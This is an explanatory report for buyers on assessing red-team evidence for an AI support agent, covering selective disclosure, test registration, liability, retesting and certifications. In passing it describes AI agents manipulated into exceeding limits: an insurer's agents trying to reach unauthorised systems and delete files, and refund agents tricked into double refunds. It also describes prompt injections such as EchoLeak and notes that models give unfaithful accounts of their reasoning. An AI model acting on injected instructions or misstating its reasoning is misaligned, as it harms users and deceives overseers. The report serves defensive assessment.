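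Schellman sells assessments of this kind, as the article discloses, and would benefit from rules that favoured accredited firms. Small research groups that are good at attacking models might not meet such rules. Desai partly allows for this, writing that technical evaluators and assurance professionals bring different skills and that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything. The article's remedies are also fairly ordinary: minimum qualifications, open methods, disclosure of commercial relationships, independent quality checks, and reports that state their scope and limits. DORA already regulates its testers' qualifications, so such rules can be written.

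On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies may choose their auditors before the standards for assessing those controls are settled.

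The support agent's vendor has not signed any such accord. If its model comes from one of the six companies, the shop may learn something from an audit under the accord about how that supplier manages risk, but the auditor won't have examined the ticket filter or the refund tool.

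## What vendors show buyers and what they leave out

By May 2026, the support agent's vendor has a test record from March, the results of two April retests and a signed statement of residual risk. When a shop asks about security, the vendor chooses which parts of this material to show.

### Four layers of disclosure

How much security evidence software vendors release tends to depend on who is asking. Anyone can read the public page. A serious prospect may get a letter, and one that signs a confidentiality agreement may get a summary. A large or insistent customer may read the full report under supervision, often on a shared screen with no copying allowed.

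| Layer | What the shop might see | What it can check | What it still can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public page | "Independent experts red-team our agent", with some badges | Whether each badge's issuer lists the product | Which release the experts attacked, and what happened |
| Attestation letter | One signed page naming release 3.3, the dates and the assumed attacker | Whether the testing firm confirms the letter, and whether release 3.3 is the one on sale | What the testers found, unless the letter gives counts |
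| Summary under a confidentiality agreement | Findings A and B, their severity and closing states, and the success counts | Whether the scope matches its own use, and whether the figures add up | Whether the vendor summarised the report fairly |
| Supervised access to the full report | Every template, run and log entry | The summary against the original | Whether the vendor has other reports |

Salesforce's *Vulnerability/Penetration Report Summary* for AI SDR – Qualified, an AI sales product, is an example of an attestation. Salesforce states that the document "does not contain details of vulnerabilities or findings" and covers only the tests performed and their scope. The company refers readers to its SOC 2 report for an outside assessment of how it resolves vulnerabilities. Salesforce is open about the omission, but a customer could read both documents without learning how many serious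 weaknesses remain open, if any. The online entry has a start date of 8 December 2025 and was last updated on 24 August 2026, so a customer should also ask which release the testers attacked.

### What ETSI expects suppliers to share

*Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), published by the European standards body ETSI as EN 304 223, sets baseline security requirements for AI. It recommends that developers share test findings with "system operators", the organisations responsible for deploying or maintaining the system. It requires developers to tell operators about any security threat they identify but cannot resolve, and operators to tell end users. A developer can therefore meet every requirement without sharing its test results, as long as it discloses the threats it could not resolve.

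Even that duty has gaps. The vendor of the support agent knows how to stop double refunds and plans to do so in the summer, so it could argue that the duty doesn't cover finding B because it can resolve that threat. The vendor also runs the agent for its customers, which may make it both developer and operator, and the shop an end user. In that case, the vendor could follow the recommendation on test findings without sharing them with the shop.

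Woolslayer (2026) notes in *Europe's New AI Security Standard* that the standard is not a legal requirement but will probably influence audits and procurement. Woolslayer works for HackerOne, which sells AI red teaming. A buyer can make the standard's recommendation on test findings binding without waiting for regulators, by putting it in the contract and changing "should" to "shall".

### What the Financial Stability Board tells buyers

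In its June 2026 consultation report, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) sets out what banks, insurers and other financial firms should do when they use someone else's AI. Their contracts should give them rights to access, audit and information, and should cover monitoring, business continuity, data and termination. They may use independent auditors or share the cost of a pooled audit.

In the report's advice on suppliers, the FSB discusses system cards and certificates such as ISO/IEC 42001 but doesn't mention red-team reports. It warns that a card may explain how a system was built but not how to integrate it safely. If a firm can't get enough information, the FSB suggests testing the product itself, starting with low-risk uses, adding human oversight, or obtaining warranties and indemnities. A firm that still can't bring the risk within its limits may decide not to use the product. In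 an example similar to the support agent, a firm bars an AI agent from all financial transactions until the firm's reviewers have tried to talk the agent into exceeding its limits.

DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that the final version of the 12 voluntary practices appeared on 15 October 2026, with additions on agents, documentation, transparency and suppliers. In one case study, a large life insurer found during testing that its AI agents could be manipulated into trying to access unauthorised systems, and one agent tried to delete data files.

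### The evidence package AIUC proposed

AIUC, which runs the AIUC-1 certification, wanted the FSB to be more specific about evidence. AIUC's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a response to the consultation report of the same name, lists what a file on an important or high-risk AI system might contain. The table condenses the list and compares it with what exists for the support agent.

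| Suggested evidence | For the support agent |
|---|---|
| The use, the system's boundary and its approved limits | Refunds requested by ticket, up to $200 |
| Versions of the model, instructions, tools, permissions and approval points | In the test record, which the vendor must update for release 3.3 |
| How important the use is, and the risk before and after controls | The vendor has stated the residual risk, but only the shop can judge the importance |
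| Intended, restricted and prohibited uses | Mostly missing, although the vendor lists refunds above $200 as untested |
| Tests of customer outcomes, fairness and redress, where relevant | Missing. Nobody has checked whether the ticket filter blocks some groups of genuine customers more often |
| Test methods, acceptance criteria, limitations and results | Complete except for acceptance criteria, which nobody set in advance |
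| Findings, severity, fixes, retests, exceptions and expiry dates | Findings A and B, both April retests and the risk acceptance that ends on 31 August |
| Monitoring thresholds, incidents and near misses | A daily alert for double refunds, with no agreed threshold for switching refunds off |
| Audit rights, notice of changes, and arrangements for continuity and exit | Left to the contract |
| A decision to approve, restrict or suspend the system | The shop's to make |

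The package combines the vendor's evidence with the customer's own decisions, so no vendor can complete it alone. AIUC suggests tailoring the contents to the reader, since a board and an auditor need different amounts of detail, but drawing every version from the same evidence. That would guard against a vendor giving its auditor and its customers different figures. AIUC did not ask the FSB to make the package compulsory.

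AIUC also advises against relying on a model's written account of its own reasoning. A vendor might show the shop a transcript in which the agent explains why it refused a suspicious refund, but the explanation may not match what the model did, a problem the FSB acknowledges in its report. Records of tool calls, limits and approvals are better evidence because someone can check them against the ledger.

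### Reasons for withholding

A report on an unfixed weakness can help attackers. The April template that produced double refunds would probably work at every shop on release 3.3, and a document sent to 300 customers won't stay secret for long. The vendor can reasonably withhold the template's wording until it has fixed and retested the refund tool. In the meantime, it can tell shops that the agent sometimes refunds an order twice, how often this happened in testing and how to limit the loss. This gives attackers a hint, but they can already file as many tickets as they like, and shops need to know about the problem to watch for it.

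A report can also expose other people's information if testers worked on live systems and recorded details of another shop's customers or settings. The vendor can remove names, or have testers use invented data from the start, as in March. The model supplier's contract may forbid the vendor to publish test results for the model. If only part of a report is confidential, the vendor should say which part it has removed.

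Counts of findings by severity give an attacker almost nothing useful. The vendor could state that it has one high and one medium finding, both reduced but not removed, and attach its severity definitions, which aren't secret either.

If a vendor doesn't show buyers the full report, an auditor or the testing firm could hold it and answer customers' written questions. A buyer might ask whether the report contains any high-severity finding missing from the summary. Their yes or no is better evidence than the vendor's own assurance, provided the vendor has released them from their duty of confidentiality and they accept responsibility for the answer.

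### Legal privilege and the Capital One ruling

Vendors also worry that a customer who loses money will use the report in court as evidence that the vendor knew about a weakness. Some therefore have their lawyers commission the test, hoping to keep the results confidential. In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects communications made to obtain legal advice, and the work-product doctrine protects material prepared because of expected litigation.

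Capital One, a US bank, relied on the second rule after a 2019 data breach that affected about 106 million people. It already had a contract with Mandiant, a security company, for help with incidents. After the breach, the bank's outside lawyers signed a new agreement under which Mandiant would do essentially the same work but report to them. Customers who sued asked for Mandiant's report. In May 2020, a federal magistrate judge in Virginia ordered the bank to hand it over, and a district judge upheld the order in June.

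The bank had not shown that the report would have looked different without the lawsuits. It had initially paid Mandiant from an existing retainer that it classed as a business expense, and it had shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountants. In a 2015 case, by contrast, the retailer Target ran two separate investigations after a breach, one for the card companies and one for its lawyers, and a court let it withhold most of the lawyers' material.

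Both rulings concern investigations after a breach. A red-team test commissioned before a sale seems even harder to protect, because its purpose is to improve and sell the product. Showing a privileged document to customers can also waive the privilege. Privilege covers the document or conversation but not the underlying facts, so a vendor that refuses to share a lawyer's memo can still tell the shop whether the agent refunds orders twice.

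### The best of five tests

Even a buyer who reads a complete report can't tell whether the vendor has less favorable ones. Suppose attacks on an agent succeed 2% of the time, and the vendor commissions five tests of 100 independent tickets each but shows customers only the one with the fewest successful attacks. A single test has a 13% chance of recording no successful attacks (0.98¹⁰⁰), but the chance that at least one of the five records none is 51%. On average, the lowest success rate among the five tests is about 0.6%.

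A shop trying to tell whether the true rate is 2% or an acceptable 0.5% would draw quite different conclusions if it knew how the vendor chose which report to show.

| | A single test | The best of five |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a clean report if the true rate is 2% | 13% | 51% |
| Chance of a clean report if the true rate is 0.5% | 61% | 99% |
| A clean report cuts the odds of a 2% rate by a factor of | 4.6 | 1.9 |
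| Upper bound on the rate after a clean report | 3.0% | 4.5% |
| A report with any success raises the odds of a 2% rate by a factor of | 2.2 | 52 |

The last row shows that a selected result can also be more informative to the buyer than an unselected one. If even the vendor's best test contains a successful attack, the agent is probably poor. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) shows that the best results from a larger set can be more or less informative than random ones, depending on how the data vary. Buyers benefit only if they know about the selection. A shop that believes it is looking at the vendor's only test will use the left-hand column when it should use the right.

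These five tests differ only by luck. A vendor can mislead buyers far more by choosing between tests of different difficulty, and the support agent's vendor already has the results to do so. It could advertise that "testers made 400 attempts to obtain an improper refund from release 3.3, and none succeeded". This is true of the April replay, but it omits the three successes in 200 tickets that new testers achieved against the same release later that month.

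### When silence is bad news

The prediction that buyers will read silence as a sign of poor quality goes back to separate 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom. Suppose five vendors have attack success rates of 1%, 3%, 5%, 7% and 9%, and buyers assume that any silent vendor has the average rate of all the silent vendors. If all five stay silent, buyers assume 5%, so the vendors with 1% and 3% gain by publishing their results. The average among the remaining three is 7%, so the vendor with 5% publishes. That raises the average to 8%, so the vendor with 7% publishes too. Buyers can then infer that the one silent vendor has the worst rate.

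The argument holds only if disclosure is cheap, buyers can verify it, and they know that the vendor has evidence to disclose. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that when investors are unsure whether a manager has information, the manager can withhold bad news.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that any vendor has never tested its product. Some silent vendors have nothing to hide, but buyers can't tell which. In the same example, the vendors with rates of 1%, 3% and 5% still publish if they have tested, but those with 7% and 9% do better by staying silent. Buyers assume that a silent vendor has a rate of about 5.9%, which is too high for an average untested vendor and too low for the two that are hiding bad results.

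Buyers may also fail to draw the right conclusion when a vendor leaves something out. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a laboratory game in which one player could reveal a number truthfully or say nothing, and another had to guess it. Players revealed good numbers and withheld poor ones. Many guessers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they repeatedly saw how their guesses had turned out. A shop that buys a support agent once every few years gets little such feedback.

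A vendor that ran five tests benefits from showing a buyer only one good one. The buyer has no obvious reason for suspicion, because the vendor has disclosed a result, and no indication that the other four tests exist.

### Registering tests before they run

Medicine had the same problem with drug trials. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared journal articles with the US drug regulator's files on all 74 registered trials of 12 antidepressants. The regulator considered 51% of the trials positive, but in the published literature 94% appeared to be, because companies had left most of the disappointing trials unpublished or presented them as successes.

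Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish trials that researchers did not register in advance. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined large US government-funded trials on heart disease. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000, when a public registry opened, found a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 published later. Better standard treatments may explain part of the fall, but registration also made it harder for researchers to change their main outcome after seeing the data.

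A similar register for red-team tests would need only a short entry before each campaign, listing the release, the testing firm, the assumed attacker, the number of trials, the scoring rule and the date results are due. The vendor would have to add a result to every entry or explain why it abandoned the test. The findings could remain confidential. A buyer who saw five entries but received one report could ask for the other four.

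A vendor that publishes a hash of each test plan can still choose which tests buyers see. The hash proves that nobody has altered the plan since, but the vendor could publish hashes for five plans and reveal only one, or test privately until it found an attack the agent could resist and then register that test. Having the testing firms register the plans would help, though a vendor could still rehearse with its own staff. No such register seems to be in general use for AI products. Until there is one, a buyer can ask the vendor to state in the contract how many tests outside firms have run on the product in the past year.

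### What a vendor is legally claiming

Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices, including omissions likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision. A vendor that advertises its agent as secure needs evidence for that claim. If the vendor leaves out the three later successes, the sentence about 400 failed attempts could be deceptive even though it is accurate.

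The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has applied this law to security claims made to business customers. In 2016, Henry Schein Practice Solutions agreed to pay $250,000 over allegations that it had told dentists its software met the industry standard for encryption when it used a weaker method. A 2025 case involved Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing on general-purpose text found it 53% accurate. The FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained or fine-tuned only on academic writing. A vendor would be making a similar claim if it advertised a low attack success rate from one kind of red-team test as if it applied to every use.

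Vendors that sell to the US government face greater liability under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover triple damages from companies that knowingly make false claims for payment. Whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of what is recovered. In 2016, the Supreme Court confirmed that a misleading half-truth can make a company liable if what it left out was material.

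MORSECORP, a defence contractor, paid $4.6 million in 2025 to settle such a case. It had reported a security score of 104, near the top of a scale that runs from −203 to 110. A consultant then told the company that the correct score was −142, and the company corrected the figure almost a year later, after receiving a subpoena. Also in 2025, Illumina paid $9.8 million over allegations that it had sold US agencies gene-sequencing systems with vulnerable software while claiming that the software met security standards. The Justice Department argued that the claims were false whether or not anyone had broken in. Like the FTC cases above, both cases ended in settlements, so no court decided whether the companies were liable.

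In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. These are requests for information and do not establish that either company misled anyone.

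A shop can't sue under the FTC Act, so it would have to rely on its contract, state law or a claim of misrepresentation. Many software contracts exclude anything the vendor said before signing. If the red-team summary influenced the decision to buy, the shop should attach it to the contract and have the vendor warrant that it is accurate.

### A reading procedure for buyers

The shop should first ask how much it could lose, because that determines how much evidence it needs. The remaining questions start with those it might be able to answer from a letter and end with those that may require the full report.

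| Question | Answer that should stop the purchase |
|---|---|
| 1. What is the most the agent could cost us before we noticed? | More than the shop can bear, with no way to set a lower limit |
| 2. Did the testers attack the version and settings we will use? | The vendor can't identify the release, model version and tool limits that they attacked |
| 3. Who attacked it, with what access and for how long? | Nobody except the team that built it |
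| 4. How many tests took place in the past year, and can we see a result for each? | The vendor won't give the number |
| 5. How many attempts were there, and how many succeeded? | The vendor offers a percentage and refuses to give the counts |
| 6. What happened to each serious finding, and who retested it? | A high-severity weakness still works, and nothing limits the loss |
| 7. What did nobody test? | The shop's main use is on the list |
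| 8. Will the vendor put these answers in the contract? | No, although it used them to make the sale |

Release 3.3 passes for the online shop. The attack in Finding B still works occasionally, but the shop can limit refunds to $1,000 a day. The jeweller wants a refund limit of $10,000, but the testers attacked an agent with a $200 limit, so the jeweller should stop at question 2. Neither purchase should be stopped because the vendor refuses to share steps for reproducing an open weakness.

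Fin, which sells its own support agent, advises buyers who are offered an AIUC-1 certificate to ask for the audit report behind it and to check which product and which version of the standard it covers. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) goes further, telling auditors to confirm that a company using AI doesn't rely only on its provider's audits, makes vendors prove they have resolved issues, and formally accepts the risk when a fix is postponed. A buyer that files the vendor's answers with its own decision will have much of what such an auditor would ask for.

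Three contract terms keep the evidence current:

- **Retesting.** The vendor has the agent attacked at least once a year and after any material change, using testers who know about earlier fixes and may design attacks to get around them. It sends the shop the counts from every test within 30 days.
- **Notice of findings.** The vendor tells the shop about any new high-severity weakness within five working days, including how to limit the harm. It may withhold the attack itself until it has retested a fix.
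- **Audit rights.** Once a year, and after any incident that costs the shop money, the shop or an auditor it chooses may read the full reports and logs. Several customers may share one audit.

The periods are suggestions, and a jeweller with more at stake might want shorter ones. A small retailer may have to accept the vendor's standard contract. It should then press hardest for notice of findings, which takes the vendor little effort, and for the right to end the contract without penalty after a serious finding. If the vendor refuses these too, the shop can still use the agent to answer questions and have its own staff issue the refunds.

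## How well a past record predicts later security

The online shop signs its contract in May 2026, relying on a record of the support agent as it was in April. A year later, that record may still describe release 3.3 accurately, but the vendor will have changed the agent and attackers will have had a year to improve.

### Which results each change undermines

A material change is one large enough that earlier test results may no longer hold. In its response to the FSB, AIUC lists ten groups of such changes. The table gives an example of each for the support agent.

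| What changes | Example | Earlier result now in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Model, version or supplier | The supplier retires the version that the testers attacked | Every success rate from March and April |
| Instructions, filters or reference material | Someone shortens the agent's instructions | Every success rate |
| Data | A shop connects its customers' addresses | The worst-case loss, which counted only refunds |
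| Tools and connected systems | The agent can now issue discount codes | The scope, since nobody has attacked the new tool |
| Permissions and limits | The refund limit rises to $500 | The expected loss, and perhaps the number of attackers |
| Memory and autonomy | The agent remembers a customer's earlier tickets | All the counted runs, since each test ticket began a fresh conversation |
| Monitoring and human oversight | The vendor switches off the alert for double refunds | The risk acceptance, which relied on that alert |
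| Hosting and suppliers | The refund service moves to another cloud provider | Any penetration test of the old set-up |
| Scale, customers or intended use | A large marketplace signs up | The estimate of 50 malicious tickets a month |
| Threats, incidents or new capabilities | Someone posts a working ticket online | The success rate to expect in live use, though the agent is the same |

AIUC recommends tracing each change to the risks, controls, tests and approvals it affects. The vendor can then repeat only the affected tests, if it can show that the change doesn't affect the rest of the system. If the change takes the agent outside its approved limits, the buyer should reconsider its decision before using the agent more widely.

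Suppose the vendor ships the lasting fix for finding B in July, and a reviewer confirms from the code that the refund tool now rejects second refunds. In September the supplier replaces the model. The reviewer's conclusion still holds because the rule doesn't depend on the model, but the success rates from the spring no longer apply. The vendor can quickly replay the old templates to check whether anything has got worse. It also needs a new campaign, since the April templates were designed to get past the old model as well as the filter.

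A newer model may be more or less resistant to prompt injection than the one it replaces. In OpenAI's own tests, prompt injections succeeded much less often on GPT-6 Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol, but more often on GPT-6 Luna than on GPT-5.6 Luna. A vendor that upgraded Luna and kept quoting its old results would understate the risk by about 30%.

### Small changes that add up

Many changes look too minor to justify a retest, but their effects can add up. If the vendor applied AIUC-1's example threshold of a 10% shift to the attack success rate and compared each release only with the one before, nine successive releases that each raised the rate by 8% would about double it without crossing the threshold.

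The vendor probably couldn't detect such small increases anyway. To detect a rise from 1.5% to 1.62% with 80% probability, it would need about 132,000 independent tickets for each release. Detecting the full doubling, from 1.5% to 3%, would take only about 1,200. The vendor should therefore compare each release with the last one that had a full campaign, and schedule the next campaign even if no single change seems to call for it.

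### The same PHP code, two years later

An old report can also become less reliable even if nobody has changed the product. In 2024, PHP, a programming language that runs roughly 70% of websites, had its first outside security audit in years. Bossuat, Loayza Meneses and colleagues, who carried out the audit for the security firm Quarkslab, say PHP's developers agreed the scope and approved the assumptions about attackers beforehand. The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025) lists 27 issues, 17 of them with security implications and three rated high. The budget covered only the most critical components.

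On 21 October 2026, PHP's developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that could let an outsider run code on a server. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer had noticed the first signs of one flaw while fixing an issue from the 2024 audit. Nobody could find a way to exploit it then, and every proposed fix had serious drawbacks, so the work repeatedly stalled. On 30 July 2026, the security firm Calif began a new audit under an OpenAI programme, and 12 days later one of its researchers reported a working attack. OpenAI reported the same underlying fault that day, and the security company Wiz reported it on 24 August. Hundreds of websites went offline on the day of the release, according to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026).

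Mihail Kirov, one of the 2024 auditors, writes in Tolmo's *We can now find flaws faster than anyone can fix them* that his team came close to finding a more serious flaw. Five people worked for 57 days and reported two defects of the same kind in the same part of PHP. They could make the software crash and suspected worse, but they recorded the problem as a way to knock a website offline. The serious version needed a slightly different input and another common server set-up, which was outside the agreed scope. On the set-up they tested, the better input would have caused the same harmless-looking crash, and Kirov thinks they would have reached the same verdict with more confidence.

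Kirov now works for Tolmo, which sells automated penetration testing, so he has a commercial interest in stressing how much the tools have improved. But the dates support his claim, since the code had the flaw throughout and by 2026 three teams could exploit it within weeks.

The published audit gave readers little warning. Kirov says the pages on both defects were blank except for a note promising details after the fixes, and two years later the details were still missing. A vendor can have good reason to withhold details of an unfixed weakness, but a buyer should ask for a date by which the vendor will fix it or explain the delay. In November, after the October fixes, PHP's developers patched seven more critical flaws, and one of those patches completed an earlier fix, as Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*.

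AI products face the same problem. Gemini 4 Argon looked secure against weaker teams of AI agents but not against stronger ones. A product that did well in last year's tests may likewise have faced a weaker team.

### Twice as many recorded flaws

PHP was part of a much larger increase in published vulnerabilities. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly published software vulnerabilities by 13 November 2026. Another tally was 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the increase to people searching code with AI.

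Some of the growth in disclosed vulnerabilities comes from changes in record-keeping. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, notes that more organisations may now issue the official identifiers. Linux developers, for example, began assigning identifiers to thousands of bug fixes in 2024 (Epoch AI, 2026). But that can't explain the sudden rise within 2026, from 5,045 disclosures in January to 10,740 in August (Greig, 2026, in *Google*). Epoch AI finds that a large jump coincided with the announcement of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April.

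Attackers use only a small share of these flaws. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports confirmed exploitation of 14 of the 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery (1.3%), about the same share as for other flaws. If that share stays the same while the total doubles, the number exploited also doubles. Other counts show a smaller rise in exploited flaws. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) cites Cisco Talos researchers who found that published flaws rose 105% from the year before, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose only 37%. Google counted 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025. At that pace, the 2026 total would be about two-thirds higher than the 2025 total.

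A clean report from 2025 is weaker evidence than it seemed at the time, because it shows only that testers found no flaws with 2025's tools. It still has some value, since most newly found flaws never lead to an attack. But the buyer should ask whether anyone has examined the login page and the refund service with current tools.

The Talos researchers expect the surge to level off once AI has worked through the old code. If so, reports on ordinary software may eventually stay valid for longer again. This seems less likely for the ticket filter, because an attacker can always try another wording.

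A published fix can help attackers find the flaw it repairs. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to compare software before and after a patch, identify the flaw and attack customers who haven't updated. A customer that stays on an old release after the vendor has published a fix may therefore be at more risk than before the fix came out.

### How often to test

Testing more often limits how out of date the record can become, but on a fixed budget each test has to be smaller. Suppose a weakness appears at a random time, and each later test has an independent chance *d* of finding it. With tests every *T* months, the weakness goes undetected for an average of

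*T* × (1/*d* − 1/2) months.

The table applies this to several schedules, with invented detection rates.

| Schedule | Chance that each test finds the weakness | Average time undetected |
|---|---|---|
| One thorough test a year | 90% | 7.3 months |
| A moderate test every quarter | 50% | 4.5 months |
| A superficial test every quarter | 20% | 13.5 months |
| A quick test with each monthly release | 10% | 9.5 months |

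The quarterly schedule beats the thorough annual test only if each quarterly test finds at least about a third of such weaknesses. A buyer who hears "we test every quarter" should therefore ask how much work goes into each test. The formula also overstates the value of frequent tests that reuse the same attacks, because those attacks won't find a weakness that none of them can trigger, however often they are run.

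The support agent's vendor can combine the schedules. It can replay the saved templates on every release, which costs little, and add new attacks in quarterly tests, such as those AIUC-1 requires. A full adaptive campaign is worth paying for once a year and after any major change to the model, tools or permissions.

The vendor should reassess before the year is up if attackers suddenly improve. AIUC counts a change in the threat environment as a reason to reassess, and a much stronger public model or a newly published attack on a similar product would qualify. If PHP's developers had received a clean audit in June 2026, they would have been wrong to rely on it until June 2027.

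### Websites that displayed a trust seal

Buyers also want to know whether vendors that pass tests and earn certificates suffer fewer successful attacks afterwards. The best-known warning comes from TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices and whose seal many sites displayed in the 2000s. Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* used safety ratings from a service called SiteAdvisor to compare certified and uncertified sites in a sample of more than 500,000 popular ones. It found that 5.4% of the certified sites were untrustworthy, against 2.5% of the others. The difference remained after adjusting for each site's popularity and, roughly, its type. Edelman discloses serving on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

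The seal probably didn't make websites worse. Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* argues that dubious sites have more to gain from a seal than sites visitors already trust, so dubious sites will be more eager to apply if the checks are lax. Sites with BBBOnline, a rival seal with somewhat stricter requirements, did better.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's conclusion, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both points are consistent with Edelman's figures, since a scheme can improve every company that joins and still have worse-than-average members if they started out worse. In addition, TRUSTe certified privacy practices, while SiteAdvisor's ratings concerned safety.

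An AI vendor with a poor security reputation has more reason than its rivals to buy a certificate quickly. More demanding tests make the certificate less attractive to vendors that need it to cover for a weak product.

### Cyber Essentials and insurance claims

Evidence from Britain seems to suggest the opposite. Cyber Essentials is a government-backed certificate for basic protection against common internet attacks. At the ordinary level, organisations assess themselves and someone verifies their answers. At the "Plus" level, an independent assessor also tests their systems.

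The UK government's *Cyber Essentials Impact Evaluation* cites 2022 insurance data in which certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than uncertified ones with the same policy. On the day the evaluation came out, a minister said in a speech, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, that certified organisations were 92% less likely to claim and that the government could now "prove" the scheme improved security.

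A lower claim rate among certified firms can't prove that certification reduces claims, because organisations choose whether to get certified. Suppose 1% of careful firms and 6% of careless firms make a claim each year, whether or not they are certified. If every certified firm is careful but only one in five uncertified firms is, 1% of certified firms and 5% of uncertified firms will claim. The certified firms' claim rate would be 80% lower even though certification had no effect.

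There are signs of this kind of selection, and the evaluation acknowledges that certified organisations may have been more security-minded from the start. The Record reports that only about 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations held a certificate, fewer than 1%, so those that did are unlikely to be typical. The evaluation surveyed 606 organisations that were or had been certified and 516 that never had been. Certified organisations rated their concern about an attack at 5.8 out of 10, against 3.7 for the others, though the scheme itself may have raised their concern. Certified organisations also thought it highly likely that they would have put the same protections in place without the certificate.

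Some real effect is still plausible, because Cyber Essentials requires specific technical measures. The evaluation cites a 2015 study in which those measures mitigated 99% of the internet-based vulnerabilities examined. A better test would compare the same firms' claims before and after certification. Another would compare the 35% of certified organisations that joined mainly because government contracts required it with similar firms whose contracts didn't. This would remove much of the difference in attitude.

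There seem to be no comparable studies of how later breaches relate to ISO/IEC 27001 (the main international standard for managing information security), SOC 2 reports or bug bounties (rewards companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws). In the evaluation, 42% of the 53 organisations certified to ISO/IEC 27001 but not Cyber Essentials said they met only some of the Cyber Essentials technical requirements. The sample is small and the answers are self-reported, but a certificate for managing security doesn't guarantee that basic protections are in place.

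A study of bug bounties would also be hard to interpret, because companies that invite reports may find more flaws and notice more break-ins, which could make them look less secure than companies that aren't looking.

### AI products that failed after testing

Some AI products with test programmes or certificates have later turned out to have serious flaws. The best-known case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security company Aim Security disclosed in June 2025. An outsider could email an employee hidden instructions, and Copilot might later follow them and leak internal data without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected. By the time of the disclosure, Microsoft's red team had tested more than 100 generative AI products, and Copilot had an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

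The certificate doesn't cover the flaw, since ISO/IEC 42001 concerns how a company manages AI. Prompt injection was a known risk for Copilot, and Microsoft had a filter meant to stop it, so any sensible red-team exercise should have covered this kind of attack. There seems to be no public record of whether Microsoft's testers had tried this route.

In January 2026 the security company AppOmni described a flaw in the AI agent platform of ServiceNow, a business software company that holds SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 assessments. Someone who knew only the email address of a customer's employee could impersonate that employee and direct the customer's AI agents. ServiceNow had already fixed the flaw. It was in the platform's identity checks, so testers who studied only the model's replies would have missed it. A penetration test could have caught it if its scope included those checks.

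Microsoft 365 Copilot failed again early in 2026, when it summarised some emails that customers had labelled confidential, despite rules meant to prevent this. Microsoft blamed an error in its code. No attacker was involved, so even an excellent red-team report might not have covered the failure. Checking those rules on each release could have caught it.

A single failure is weak evidence against a test programme. Suppose a red team reduces the chance that a product has a serious flaw from 30% to 10%. A company with 100 products would still have about ten with serious flaws, and critics could name all ten without showing that the programme had failed. To judge the programme, they would need to compare the share of tested products that had serious flaws with the share among similar untested products. Famous products also attract more researchers, so their flaws are more likely to become public.

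### When the number of findings falls

The number of weaknesses a test finds depends on how many exist and what share of them the testers find. Vendors like to show that this number falls with each test, but the fall can have either cause. Suppose a product has ten weaknesses and the testers find half, so they report five. If next year's report lists two, the vendor may have cut the weaknesses to four, with the testers again finding half, or all ten may remain and a cheaper team may have found only a fifth of them.

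The fall from five findings to two may also be due to chance. If neither the product nor the testing had changed, seven findings over two years would show a drop at least this large about 23% of the time.

A rising count is just as hard to interpret. Talos counted an average of about 100 Microsoft security advisories a month before June 2026 and 1,415 in October, but Microsoft's software almost certainly didn't become 14 times less secure in a few months. More reports don't always mean more flaws either. PHP's security team published 15 vulnerabilities between July and October while working through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce.

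To tell whether findings fell because the product improved or because the testing weakened, the vendor can have the new team attack both the old release and the new one without saying which is which. If the team finds five weaknesses in the old release and two in the new one, the product has probably improved. If it finds two in each, the fall from last year's five probably reflects weaker testing. Testing both releases roughly doubles the cost, so a vendor might do it only every second year. In other years, it should at least report the person-days, tools and scope alongside each count, so that buyers can see whether the testing also shrank.
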